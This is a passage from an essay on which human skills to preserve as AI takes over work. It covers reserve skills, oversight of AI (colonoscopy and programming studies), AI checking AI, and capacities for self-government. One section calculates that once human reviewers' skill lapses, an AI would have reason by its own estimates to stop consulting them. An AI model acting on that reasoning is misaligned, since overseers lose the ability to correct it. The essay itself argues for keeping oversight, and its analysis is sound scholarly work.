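Mobility also explains how engagement can peak at intermediate reliability. An AI that never fails gives workers no practice in coping alone, so a firm can't attract them by promising skill. One that fails constantly gives them little good work to learn from and reduces the profit on each worker the firm attracts. In the paper's illustration, the peak comes when the AI fails about half the time. The peak weakens or disappears if workers learn only from the AI's successes or only from its failures. Without mobility there is no peak, and a firm that expects a more reliable AI never engages its workers more. An AI would have to fail less than half the time before anyone trusted it with a railway,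 so for the systems that matter here, greater reliability reduces engagement with or without mobility.

Liability insurance might encourage firms to keep their people in practice if insurers charged less to those that did. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026) argues that this would work only if insurers inspected how staff actually work with the AI. Offering more cover without inspection would not show which firms have a real reserve of skills.

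### When AI hardly ever fails

This reason for preserving skills weakens as AI becomes more reliable, because in the formula the value of a reserve skill is proportional to the chance of failure. In Singh, Ghosh and Dai's illustrative example of a single firm, the firm has stopped keeping anyone in practice by the time the AI's expected failure rate falls to 10%.

Meanwhile, practice gets harder to arrange. With the same learning and erosion rates, a worker needs 57% engagement to keep their skill steady when the AI fails 45% of the time, 86% when it fails 10% of the time, and 98% when it fails 1% of the time. At 98%, there is almost no point in having the AI. *The Institutional Window* (2026), which builds on the model, calls this the reliability paradox. The paradox is less severe if workers also learn by checking work that the AI got right. If they learned half as fast from that as from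 failures, the 98% would fall to about 54%. Simulators could also help, since they supply as many failures as a trainer wants. Still, someone who defends human skills only as a reserve should expect to give up most of them if AI keeps improving.

One reply is that the loss may grow as the chance of failure shrinks. A country that trusts its AI more will hand more over to it and keep fewer alternatives, so a rare failure could do far more damage. In the railway example, once the chance of failure is 0.1%, the skill is worth its upkeep only if the loss has risen from $10 billion to about $67 billion. A loss that large is conceivable if food and medicine depend on the system. But the calculation assumes that dispatchers could still avert 30% of the larger loss, and a few dispatchers might avert a much smaller share of a national collapse than of a month of disrupted freight.

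It may be that nobody knows the chance of failure well enough to apply the rule. If the yearly chance is 1%, the railway has a 90% chance of going ten years without a failure. If it is 0.1%, the chance is 99%. Ten years without a failure therefore barely help distinguish the two rates, although only the higher one justifies keeping the dispatchers. This uncertainty is a reason to be cautious about letting a skill disappear when nobody could bring it back.

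A better reply, in my judgement of the arguments' relative strength, concerns failures that strike many places at once.

Suppose 100 hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their planning system in a given year. If they use unrelated systems, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million, and a hospital in trouble can send its patients to a neighbour. If they all use the same system, they all lose it together once in a hundred years on average, and no neighbour can help. Each hospital's own risk is 1% in both cases, so a hospital that applies the insurance rule to itself will undervalue the skill. Singh, Ghosh and Dai leave this out, because a firm's loss in their model does not depend on whether the AI is working elsewhere.

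This reply assumes that people would have time to act and would still have the tools, premises and supplies the work requires. It also assumes that they would be a better backup than the alternatives, such as a second AI or simple older software. A second AI is likely to be cheaper than a staff of practiced humans and better at the job. But humans would probably not fail at the same time and for the same reason as the main AI, whereas two AI systems might share a supplier, a data centre or a flaw. That advantage is smaller if the humans learned everything they know from the system that failed.

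If the reply works, it supports preserving skills that would help in many different failures. A skill's value as a reserve is the sum of what it would save in each failure, so a modest ability to keep patients alive with basic equipment could be more valuable than expertise in one planning procedure. The reply also supports drills in which whole teams work without AI, since a widespread failure would take away the colleagues and suppliers each expert relies on.

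## Skills needed to check what AI does

An AI can keep running while doing the wrong thing, and nobody will take over if nobody notices. Oversight therefore requires people who can examine the AI's work and recognize when it is bad. This ability differs from the reserve skills needed for recovery, when the AI has visibly stopped working and people must replace it. A person can have either ability without the other, as when a film critic can spot a badly edited scene but couldn't edit one.

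### What counts as an oversight skill

An oversight skill is a skill whose loss would lower the chance that people catch a serious error, given the checking tools they have. Suppose people and tools together catch a share q₁ of serious errors while people have the skill, and a share q₀ once they have lost it. The skill is worth its yearly upkeep c if

n × L × (q₁ − q₀) > c

where n is the number of serious errors the AI makes in a year and L is the loss that catching one of them prevents.

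How much a skill adds to oversight depends heavily on the tools used with it. Suppose software catches 90% of the errors in a hospital's drug orders, and pharmacists catch half of the rest. The pharmacists raise the total from 90% to 95%. If better software catches 99%, pharmacists who catch half of the rest add only half a percentage point. If they notice only the errors that the software also flags, their skill adds nothing. A skill can therefore stop being an oversight skill without anyone getting worse at it, or become one if the hospital buys an AI that makes a new kind of mistake.

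Better AI makes fewer errors, which lowers n in the formula, but people give it larger tasks, which may raise L. Its work may also become harder to judge, so a person would need more skill to catch the same share of errors.

### Why a well-meaning AI would want people to check it

An AI that cares about people might seem to have no need of overseers. One argument that it should want them anyway runs as follows:

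1. A well-meaning AI cannot be certain that its own values are right.
2. If they are wrong, it may not find out by reviewing its own conduct, because it would judge that conduct by the same values.
3. People could correct it, but only if they can judge what it does.
4. People lose that ability, or never gain it, if the AI does all the work.
5. The expected benefit of correction is greater than the cost of keeping people able to provide it.
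6. The AI therefore has reason to help keep the necessary skills alive.

The premise about uncertainty seems to hold for Russell's machine, which learns what people want from their behaviour. Behaviour is an unreliable guide, so a machine that understood where its values came from should keep some doubt about them. But an AI could also have bad values and no doubts about them. The argument would then give it no reason to preserve people's skills, though its makers would have a stronger reason to do so.

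An AI could discover a fault in its own values, for example by noticing that two of them conflict or that people keep complaining. Complaints depend on people's judgement, though, so they support the argument for preserving that judgement as much as they weaken it.

The value of human review depends on the reviewers' skill. Suppose an AI has a plan with a 90% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 10% chance of doing 50 units of harm because the AI has misread what people want. If the AI goes ahead without review, the average result is 4 units of good. If people review the plan first and always judge correctly, the average rises to 9. If they approve everything, it stays at 4, and if they decide by coin toss, it falls to 2 because they block good plans as often as bad ones.

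More generally, if reviewers stop a harmful plan with probability d and a good one with probability f, the average result is

9(1 − f) − 5(1 − d)

Consulting human reviewers is better than going ahead without review only if d is more than 1.8 times f. Once reviewers fall below that standard, even a well-meaning AI would calculate that consulting them does more harm than good. An AI that wants to remain correctable should therefore help its reviewers maintain their skills, because once those skills lapse, it would have reason, by its own estimates, not to listen to them.

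People often judge work by its results, which works when the results come quickly and are easy to read. A patient can tell whether the pain has gone without knowing anything about surgery. But a growth that a doctor misses today may take years to become a cancer, and by then the same fault could have affected thousands of other patients.

A more awkward problem is that the argument is about mistaken values, which people can often spot without technical skill. A patient who wants to spend their last months at home can object to daily hospital visits without knowing any physics. Technical skill matters when a choice about values is hidden in technical detail. A radiotherapy plan, for example, balances the dose to the tumour against damage to nearby organs, and only someone who can read the plan will see that the AI has struck a balance the patient would refuse. The argument from uncertain values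 therefore supports preserving fewer technical skills than it first seems. The case for preserving the other skills has to rest on ordinary mistakes of fact and reasoning, which an AI with perfect values could still make.

The last two premises are partly empirical. The evidence about skills is mixed on whether people lose the ability to judge. Whether keeping that ability is worth the resources it takes depends on whether something else can do the checking with fewer.

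### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a less demanding method can do most of the checking. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Suppose a team of AI agents writes a proof of this theorem far too long to check by hand.

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed logical rules. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) notes that a checker either verifies a result or returns a detailed list of errors within seconds. If it verifies an AI's proof, nobody has to follow the AI's reasoning to know that the theorem is true. If mathematicians lost the ability to follow such reasoning, they might lose something they value for its own sake, but they would not lose an oversight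 skill, because the checker would still catch a false step.

Somebody has to understand what the agents proved. If a slip in the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem limited the exponent n to multiples of 4, the checker would still accept a correct proof, but the result would follow from a case that Fermat settled in the seventeenth century. Many people could spot that slip, because the theorem uses only ideas from school arithmetic. But much of modern mathematics concerns objects that take pages to define, and a mistake in a definition can make a deep theorem trivial, so reading those statements takes a specialist. Somebody should also confirm that the proof adds no assumptions and that the checker is sound, though the same checker can be used for any number of proofs.

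With the checker, people no longer need to follow a very long argument, only to read a statement and its definitions. Something similar is possible in software when engineers can prove that a program meets its specification, though they still have to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

Most work has no such check. Bisht and colleagues describe the search for solid materials that could carry charge in batteries. A standard quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect sign of whether a material is stable. Making the material can take months, and scientists must then interpret the result before it counts as evidence. Experienced researchers sometimes recognize that a measurement looks too clean but can't explain how they know. That kind of judgement is hard to build into a tool or recover from written records.

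### How much of a skill checking takes

Without a mechanical check, catching an AI's omissions takes nearly all the skill needed to do the task unaided, while rejecting its false alarms takes only part of that skill. For example, some AIs watch the video during a colonoscopy and draw a box around anything that looks like a polyp. If the AI marks a fold of healthy tissue, the doctor only has to recognize that it isn't a polyp, but the doctor will find a polyp the AI missed only by searching the bowel as carefully as if there were no AI. Similarly, a lawyer reviewing an AI's draft will find it much easier to look up a doubtful citation than to notice that the best argument is missing.

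For omissions, then, oversight requires almost the same skills as recovery. If a hospital trained its doctors only to judge the boxes the AI draws, they would be unable to catch what it did not mark.

Doctors using AI during colonoscopy still miss many adenomas. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* describes a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that pooled 44 randomized trials. In some of them, patients had two examinations in a row, so researchers could see what the first had missed. Doctors missed 35.3% of adenomas when working alone and 16.1% when working with AI.

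### The colonoscopy studies

The AI generally helps while it is switched on. Across those 44 trials, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma rose from 36.7% to 44.7%. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and found that three widely tested systems raised detection by 15% to 26% in relative terms. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a similar benefit outside trials, in an American study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies.

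The effect on the doctors is less clear. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the fall in unaided detection from 28.4% to 22.4% mentioned earlier. It covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. From late 2021, the centres used an AI system for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the system was introduced, excluding the first 100 procedures at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to it.

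The two rates come from 795 patients examined before the AI arrived and 648 examined after. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower in the second group. On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3%, which was also lower than before the AI arrived. That difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, doctors and AI together were missing more adenomas than the doctors had previously missed alone. It would also mean that some trials overstate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whose unaided work has already declined.

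The decline in detection rates has other possible explanations. Poland suspended a screening program in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned that the heavier workload might have caused the decline (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as one would expect if those earlier rates had been high by chance. Budzyń and two co-authors later described the work as a source of hypotheses, not a definitive result.

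Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They measured the percentage of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal, so the AI neither improved nor clearly harmed their detection. The seven less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then to 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, their detection rate after the AI was removed was no better than before they had used it.

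The estimated change in the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp was a 7% fall, with a plausible range from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. A decline as large as the Polish one would be outside that range, though the two studies counted different things. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret because they were still learning during the study, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase.

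Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. They point to an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when AI was helping. Perhaps the doctors still knew how to search but had got into the habit of searching less.

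If doctors keep the skill but search less while using the AI, a hospital that lost its AI could expect them to perform as well as before fairly soon. Oversight would still suffer, because doctors have to check the AI while they are using it, which is when they search least. Training would not help much, since they already have the skill. The hospital would need to find ways to keep them looking.

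van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, offer a more relaxed reading. They distinguish automation bias, which is deferring to a wrong suggestion, from skill reallocation, in which clinicians practice less of what the tool does well and turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor might spend less effort scanning each frame and more on exposing the hidden parts of the bowel. On this view, the change becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the AI is absent, degraded or misleading. The letter recommends regular practice with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Those records would be useful, but neither measures how many of the AI's misses a doctor catches, which is what the definition of an oversight skill turns on.

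It is also unclear whether the errors in these studies were serious. In the Polish data, doctors found advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, as often after AI was introduced as before. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in *Endoscopy*, discusses a three-year Japanese study. Doctors in that study kept up their overall detection without AI, but they found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that the AI may draw attention to trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients examined with and without AI may have differed in ways the data do not show. Still, a hospital that tracked only the number of adenomas could miss a decline in the detection of advanced adenomas and cancers.

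The evidence on doctors is thin. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on clinical deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

### Programmers learning a new library

People who never learned to do the work may find it even harder to check. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

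The quiz tested whether people could find errors in code, understand what code does and explain the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out questions about writing code, partly because an AI or a web search can easily fix syntax errors. The quiz was therefore closer to a test of oversight than of recovery. According to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company behind the experiment, the AI group averaged 50% and the group without AI averaged 67%, with the widest gap on finding errors. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, but everyone in it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

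Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four participants who handed all the coding to the AI averaged 39%. Seven who asked it only about concepts, and fixed their own errors, averaged 65% and took just two and a half minutes longer. Two others, who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, also did well. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who scored higher may already have been better programmers.

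Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them. If that is right, an employer can't assume that people will remain good at checking code after they stop writing it. Writing code would then be an oversight skill even if nobody needed people to write any, because if people lost it, fewer of them would eventually be able to find faults. Questioning the AI's code, as two participants did, may be another way to learn, which a larger trial could test.

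The experiment lasted about an hour and measured what people had just learned, so it does not show how working programmers change over several years. It is still relevant to the common situation in which developers use AI for work they could not do before, and so depend on it where they are least able to judge it. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and about 37% described using AI in this way.

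People may not realize how little of AI's work they can judge. *AI as Teammate* cites research in which people who relied more on AI detected fewer of its errors but remained just as confident. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly different pattern from a small university pilot without a control group. Participants used AI most often for difficult problems and stayed confident in the answers, but became less confident that they could prove them correct.

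Practice without AI may be hard to protect even when everyone agrees to it. In two early pilots of the Trio experiment, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, some after explicit warnings. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian colonoscopy studies, as saying that there is no established solution to deskilling.

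### Can AI check AI?

This effort might be unnecessary if a second AI could do the checking. It would be cheap, would never get bored, and could examine every decision instead of a sample. It might also understand the work better than any person. If AI checkers catch nearly everything, human skill adds little to q₁, so by the definition of an oversight skill, people need not preserve it.

A common argument for keeping human checkers is that AI systems may share the same faults. Suppose two AI checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If a shared fault makes the second checker miss half of what the first one missed, 5% get past both. The figure is also 5% if the second checker is a person who catches only half of all errors but whose misses are unrelated to the AI's. A fairly poor human checker can therefore be as useful as a much better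 AI checker, provided the person makes different mistakes.

Direct evidence that AI systems share faults is harder to find than evidence that they resemble one another. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers to propose scientific hypotheses, and the models converged on similar ones. This suggests that a second model may miss ideas the first left out, though it doesn't show that the models make the same errors. Bisht and colleagues also cite an experiment in which one model learned another's bias from number sequences alone, which the other had generated. No individual sequence showed the bias, so a developer who trained a checker on another model's output might pass on a fault without noticing.

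Letting AI systems argue with each other doesn't necessarily help. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that debate among similar AI agents adds little to a simple majority vote, because on average a round of debate doesn't change their expected beliefs.

The reply has limits, because developers could build AI checkers from different data and by different methods, and people sometimes miss the same errors as the AI. A doctor who looks only where the AI has drawn a box will miss what the AI missed, and a programmer who learned everything from the AI may have learned its mistakes. Different checkers help less with mistaken values, because a dozen AI systems could all have learned the same wrong account of what people want. People have evidence of what they want that doesn't depend on those systems, although they can be wrong too.

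Even where human checkers are worth having, they cannot review every case. How many people need the skill depends on whether an error repeats. Suppose an AI mishandles one case in every thousand in the same way. A reviewer who always recognizes the fault needs to examine about 3,000 random cases to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. A reviewer who recognizes it half the time needs about 6,000 cases, and one who recognizes it a tenth of the time needs about 30,000. A small expert team could therefore check millions of decisions for repeated faults by sampling, and would need to review far fewer cases than a less skilled team. But sampling does not help a patient whose polyp the AI missed unless that patient's case is in the sample. Otherwise, the doctor performing the procedure must have the skill and be using it to catch the polyp.

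## Capacities people need to govern their own lives

The two reasons given so far for preserving skills weaken as AI improves, because better AI fails less often and makes fewer mistakes. Yao imagines the extreme case, an AI that carries out every task flawlessly. Given a goal, some constraints and a role in an institution, it chooses effective means, gets the facts right, and avoids privacy, safety and bias failures. It can also explain how its output follows from the goal. But it has no rightful authority to decide which goals to pursue, whose interests count or who must answer for the result.

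Whether reserve skills pass this test depends on whether "flawless" includes always being available. An AI that never makes a mistake can still become unavailable if a storm cuts the power or the company that runs it goes bankrupt, and people would then need reserve skills as much as before. If the AI is also always available, p in the insurance rule is zero, and the rule no longer justifies maintaining any reserve skill.

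People would no longer need most oversight skills either, since the AI makes no errors of fact or reasoning. They would still have to check that they gave it the right goal. Suppose a city tells the AI to minimize average driving time, and it makes pedestrians wait longer at every crossing. The AI has done its task perfectly, but somebody has to notice that the goal left out people on foot.

Noticing this requires a sense of what the roads are for, and little engineering knowledge. That sense falls under a third ground for preserving competences, self-government. A competence qualifies if people who lost it could no longer set their own goals, ask for reasons, or contest or refuse what an AI does for them, even with the help available.

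In Yao's thought experiment, people still need to govern themselves, but this is partly because the setup gives the AI no authority over goals, which leaves people to choose them. Someone could object that an AI wise enough to choose good goals should have that authority, and the thought experiment doesn't address that objection.

### Five capacities

Yao arrives at five capacities by following a delegated task from start to finish and looking for points where people could lose control of it.

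Governing one's own life begins with **setting ends**, which means stating, questioning and changing goals. A city planning its roads could aim for faster traffic, safer walking, lower emissions or more revenue. An AI can work out what each would cost, but the costs don't settle which matters most. Yao worries that if an AI always offers goals already ranked and ready to carry out, people will forget that they could have asked a different question.

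**Giving reasons** means connecting a result to considerations that other people can examine. A public agency might correctly refuse someone a disability benefit, yet nobody the applicant can reach can explain the reasons for the rule. Sending the applicant their eligibility score does not help unless someone can explain why that score should decide the matter.

The same applicant may want to challenge the rule itself, perhaps because it is unfair to people whose illness comes and goes. **Contesting** the rule requires some knowledge of what to ask, and officials who will treat the applicant's experience as evidence. People who have never learned how to use an appeals process will get little benefit from it.

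Yao pairs **refusing and revising** because saying no achieves little without an alternative. A patient may have the right to opt out of automated triage, but if opting out adds three weeks to the wait, few patients can use that right. The clinic must also be able to treat people some other way. Part of the case for reserve skills therefore still holds even when the AI is flawless and always available, because people can't refuse a service that nobody else knows how to provide.

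The last capacity, **participating**, concerns practices in which people learn judgement from one another. At a hospital case conference, junior doctors hear how experienced colleagues deal with uncertainty. If an AI summarised the cases instead, its summaries might be better than the meeting's, but the juniors would not have to defend a diagnosis in front of people who disagreed. Participation seems to be a way of acquiring the other four capacities more than a separate one. Yao acknowledges that the five overlap and proposes them as a minimum, without empirical validation.

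### Why a few experts are not enough

Self-government requires more than a few people with the necessary capacities, whereas a navy can make do with a few officers who navigate by the stars. Suppose ten officials in a ministry understand the benefits rule perfectly, but the applicant cannot reach them, the caseworker only passes on what the AI decided, and no public body discusses the rule. Each person assumes that somebody else understands the decision, and the applicant cannot question it.

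Yao would therefore spread these capacities among the people a system affects, among the caseworkers, teachers and doctors who stand between them and the system, and among the communities that argue over standards. Yao compares this to democracy, where citizens leave lawmaking to representatives but must remain able to criticize, organize against and replace them. If only a small group could do this, everyone else would depend on its goodwill. AI could create such a group by making the people who design templates and approve exceptions more capable while everyone else only receives results.

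This doesn't require everyone to learn how the AI works. A tenant can challenge a housing decision without understanding the allocation algorithm. Yao thinks the need becomes urgent when three conditions all hold: the AI handles something with serious consequences, people treat its output as evidence of human or institutional judgement, and those affected need a way to get reasons, refuse or seek a change. A letter denying benefits meets these conditions, but autocomplete in a casual message does not. The second condition seems unnecessary, though, because an applicant needs reasons just as much when the agency admits that nobody there exercised any judgement.

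### The fundamental skills approach

*The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a talk by Kaisa Kärki and Michael Laakasuo, comes to a similar view by way of the philosophy of education. The talk was part of the 2026 conference of the ESPP, the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Kärki and Laakasuo see nothing wrong with using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but they do see something wrong with relying on a language model to choose whom to date, or to write one's first academic essay. They explain the difference by saying that people should avoid losing the skills that build individual or collective autonomy. These fall into three classes:

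- general capacities for making informed decisions over the course of a life;
- skills and capacities for reaching and maintaining democratic decisions;
- skills and capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral cognition and decisions based on values.

The classification works well for the vacuum cleaner and the date. The calculator is harder to classify, because someone with no feel for numbers can't make an informed decision about a loan. Kärki and Laakasuo, like Ferdman, need to know which capacities an activity exercises before they can classify it.

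The first of their four arguments is about unhealthy dependence. The natural way to develop it is to say that people who can't make up their minds without an AI are at the mercy of whoever controls it. Some dependence is healthy, since everyone depends on farmers and dentists. But a patient who is unhappy with one dentist can usually find another. The argument therefore works best for the capacities people need to compare services and leave a bad one.

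Another argument is that a large electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can disable electronics over a wide area, would leave people with no AI to consult. This is a good reason to preserve some skills, but only as a backup. Finding clean water and treating wounds, which this theory doesn't count as fundamental skills, would be at least as urgent for survivors as planning their lives. Survivors would also have to agree on how to share what they had, so the argument gives some support to preserving the skills of democratic decision-making. But that support would disappear if engineers protected all the equipment against a pulse, and autonomy would matter as much as before.

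A person with diabetes who would die without manufactured insulin can still be fully in charge of their own life. The pulse may only be meant to show that anyone who would be helpless without AI is not autonomous now, but the same reasoning would wrongly imply that the person with diabetes is not autonomous either.

A more direct argument appeals to the value of autonomy. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, defines autonomy as a person's capacity to determine the course of their own life, from their own motives and without external control. Krook imagines an AI that acts in humanity's best interests but still ends human autonomy by putting everyone under something like a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for an adult who cannot make them well. People might be content with this, but slaveholders in the American South also said their slaves were happy. Krook concludes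 that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy.

Krook supports the comparison with slavery by saying that people deprived of freedom can't be truly happy. The argument is better without that claim, because even if a slave were truly happy, the owner would have no right to run the slave's life. The comparison also fits less well when people choose to delegate and can stop. And the claim that nothing could compensate for any loss of autonomy seems too strong, since people who join an army give up much control over their lives for pay or for a cause.

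The remaining argument appeals to a child's right to an open future, an idea the philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced in 1980. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that Feinberg wanted some adult rights held in trust for children until they grow up. For example, someone who cuts off a baby's legs violates the baby's future right to walk, even though the baby can't walk yet. The trustee has to protect these rights from parents and partly from the children themselves. Similarly, a child whose AI makes every decision may reach adulthood unable to make decisions.

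Of the four arguments, this one is the most useful against never-skilling. It also helps with a gap in Russell's case for machines that stand back, which had little to offer a generation content with dependence. Charles Ess, who writes on the ethics of technology, describes an extreme case in which people don't suffer from their lack of freedom because they have forgotten, or never learned, what autonomy was. Such people can still have been wronged, just as a trustee who spends a child's inheritance wrongs the child even if he has raised the child not to care about money.

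A child's right to an open future does not protect adults who let their own capacities lapse. *Feinberg, Mills, and the Child's Right to an Open Future* reports that people debating genetic selection disagree considerably about what threatens this right. No upbringing can keep every option open, because an hour spent practicing the violin cannot be spent studying chemistry. The argument from this right therefore supports general capacities for choosing more clearly than it supports any particular skill.

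### Does the case depend on AI lacking moral judgement?

Kärki and Laakasuo put moral cognition among the things AI can't simulate. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that a person of good judgement sees what a situation calls for without applying rules, and that nobody could codify this ability. For example, a targeting system might correctly identify enemy soldiers who are lawful targets, yet miss something that makes attacking them wrong. Wood and Rebera add that if people could codify such judgement, they would probably have programmed it into machines already.

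That doesn't show that machines can't have it. Machines learned to recognize faces from examples, without developers writing down the rules, and Wood and Rebera describe systems that form patterns nobody programmed. No training set could include every factor that might matter in a battle, but no soldier's training could either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) makes the more modest claim that present AI agents are severely lacking in the capacity for moral decisions. It cites work from 2020 and 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since then.

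"Simulate" could also mean two things. If it means reaching the verdicts a good judge would reach, the claim that an AI can't do this may well be false, or soon become false. If it means caring about what is right or bearing responsibility for a choice, the claim may be true however good the AI's verdicts are. But the claim would then need a further argument for why people should make the choice themselves when the AI would choose just as well.

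People who can't weigh what matters to them can't make informed decisions about their lives, and citizens who can't do so have little to contribute to a democratic decision. Moral judgement therefore belongs in the first two classes whether or not AI can match it, and the case for preserving it doesn't depend on the claim under either reading. If the case relied on AI's weakness, each improvement in AI would weaken it, which is the mistake Yao's test is meant to prevent.

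### Delegating to a trusted adviser

People can delegate a great deal and remain autonomous. Someone may leave their savings to an adviser, their health to a doctor and their holidays to a spouse, and still run their own life. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI assistants, treats delegation to an AI the same way. The user stays in charge if the delegation is explicit and they can revoke or renegotiate it at any time.

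People need to be able to revoke a delegation, which takes some competence as well as a mechanism for doing it. To dismiss a financial adviser at the right moment, they must know what they want the money for, notice when the adviser isn't serving that purpose, and have some idea of what else they could do. That is much less than they would need to know to manage the money themselves. So people can lose most of the skills used in the tasks they delegate and still be autonomous, provided they keep the smaller set they need to supervise and end the delegation.

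Final approval doesn't guarantee that people govern their own lives. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) points out that people who have the final choice over something an AI has made do not necessarily control what that thing does. A tenant might approve a polite AI-written email to a landlord without seeing that it gives up a claim to the deposit. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that people distinguish between how much work an AI should carry out, how closely they should stay involved, how much it should lead, and who should make the important decisions. The participants' answers show what they would like to keep, which may differ from what they could still do after years of delegation.

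An AI is also harder to leave than a human adviser. A person usually has several advisers and can ask one about another, whereas a single AI might advise its user on money, health and friendships, and also on whether to rely on it less. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) rates delegation to an AI as moderate when a user repeatedly asks what to do, typically three or more times in a conversation, and the AI recommends specific actions without helping the user think the decision through. Counting these requests doesn't show whether the user is unable to decide or just tired that evening.

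Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, think the danger is unstructured delegation, in which AI takes over evaluation and people take on no new roles in return. They would leave goals and value judgements to people. That division protects autonomy only if people practice setting goals and making those judgements. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) treats autonomy as a practice rather than a possession, and proposes that clinicians commit to a judgement before they see what the AI recommends. The same habit could help someone choosing a job, and would take only a few minutes. But an AI that insists that the user judge first, when the user just wants an answer, may be paternalistic, a problem that *Positive Alignment* (2026) raises.

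### If AI could also choose ends well

Yao's imaginary AI has no authority over goals, but a real one might become very good at choosing them. That would not be enough for some goals, because part of what makes them good for a person is that the person chose them. An AI might correctly predict that two people would be happy together, but if it arranged their marriage without asking them, they would not have a marriage they chose. Few people would mind, however, if an AI picked their pension fund, so long as the fund did well. The argument therefore protects the capacity to make a limited number of central choices.

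Communities face a different problem, because one person's goals may conflict with another's. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines whether a superintelligent AI could have the right to decide for a community. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer that someone who knows better is the boss. A doctor may know what a patient should eat, for example, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to control the patient's diet.

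Estlund's point shows that wisdom isn't sufficient for authority, but not that an AI could never have authority. Joseph Raz's theory leaves more room for that possibility. It holds that an authority is legitimate if following its directives helps people do what they already have reason to do. They don't need to understand its reasoning and can go by its track record. But Rost notes that Raz limits this to cases where people can evaluate the authority's performance independently. So even Raz's theory gives people a reason to preserve their ability to judge how well things are going, though not their ability to design policies.

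Philip Pettit holds that people are not free if anyone has an uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. By this standard, a perfectly benevolent AI would still dominate people who had no effective way to contest its decisions. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly objects that citizens give those who govern them only conditional authority, and that nobody would seem qualified to enforce the conditions against a judge that everyone considered superintelligent.

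The case for preserving self-government capacities is also most vulnerable here. Rost suspects that if an AI is far enough ahead, people may be unable to follow its reasons or tell when its interference is arbitrary, and that better institutions would not solve this. More practice or education might not solve it either. If so, people who want to govern themselves would have to limit the power they give to AI while they can still understand what they are giving up. Personal choices are less affected, because someone can know that they don't want to leave their home town even if they can't follow a superintelligent AI's argument for moving.

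## Skills valued for their own sake

Reserve skills, oversight skills and the capacities for self-government are worth preserving because of what people can do with them. Some skills may also have intrinsic value, which would make them worth having even if a machine did the job better and nothing ever went wrong. In Ferdman's Everest example, a helicopter passenger gets the same view as a climber, and being on top of a mountain is worth nothing in itself, yet only the climber seems to have achieved anything. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, uses this comparison to argue that reaching the summit is an achievement only if it is difficult.

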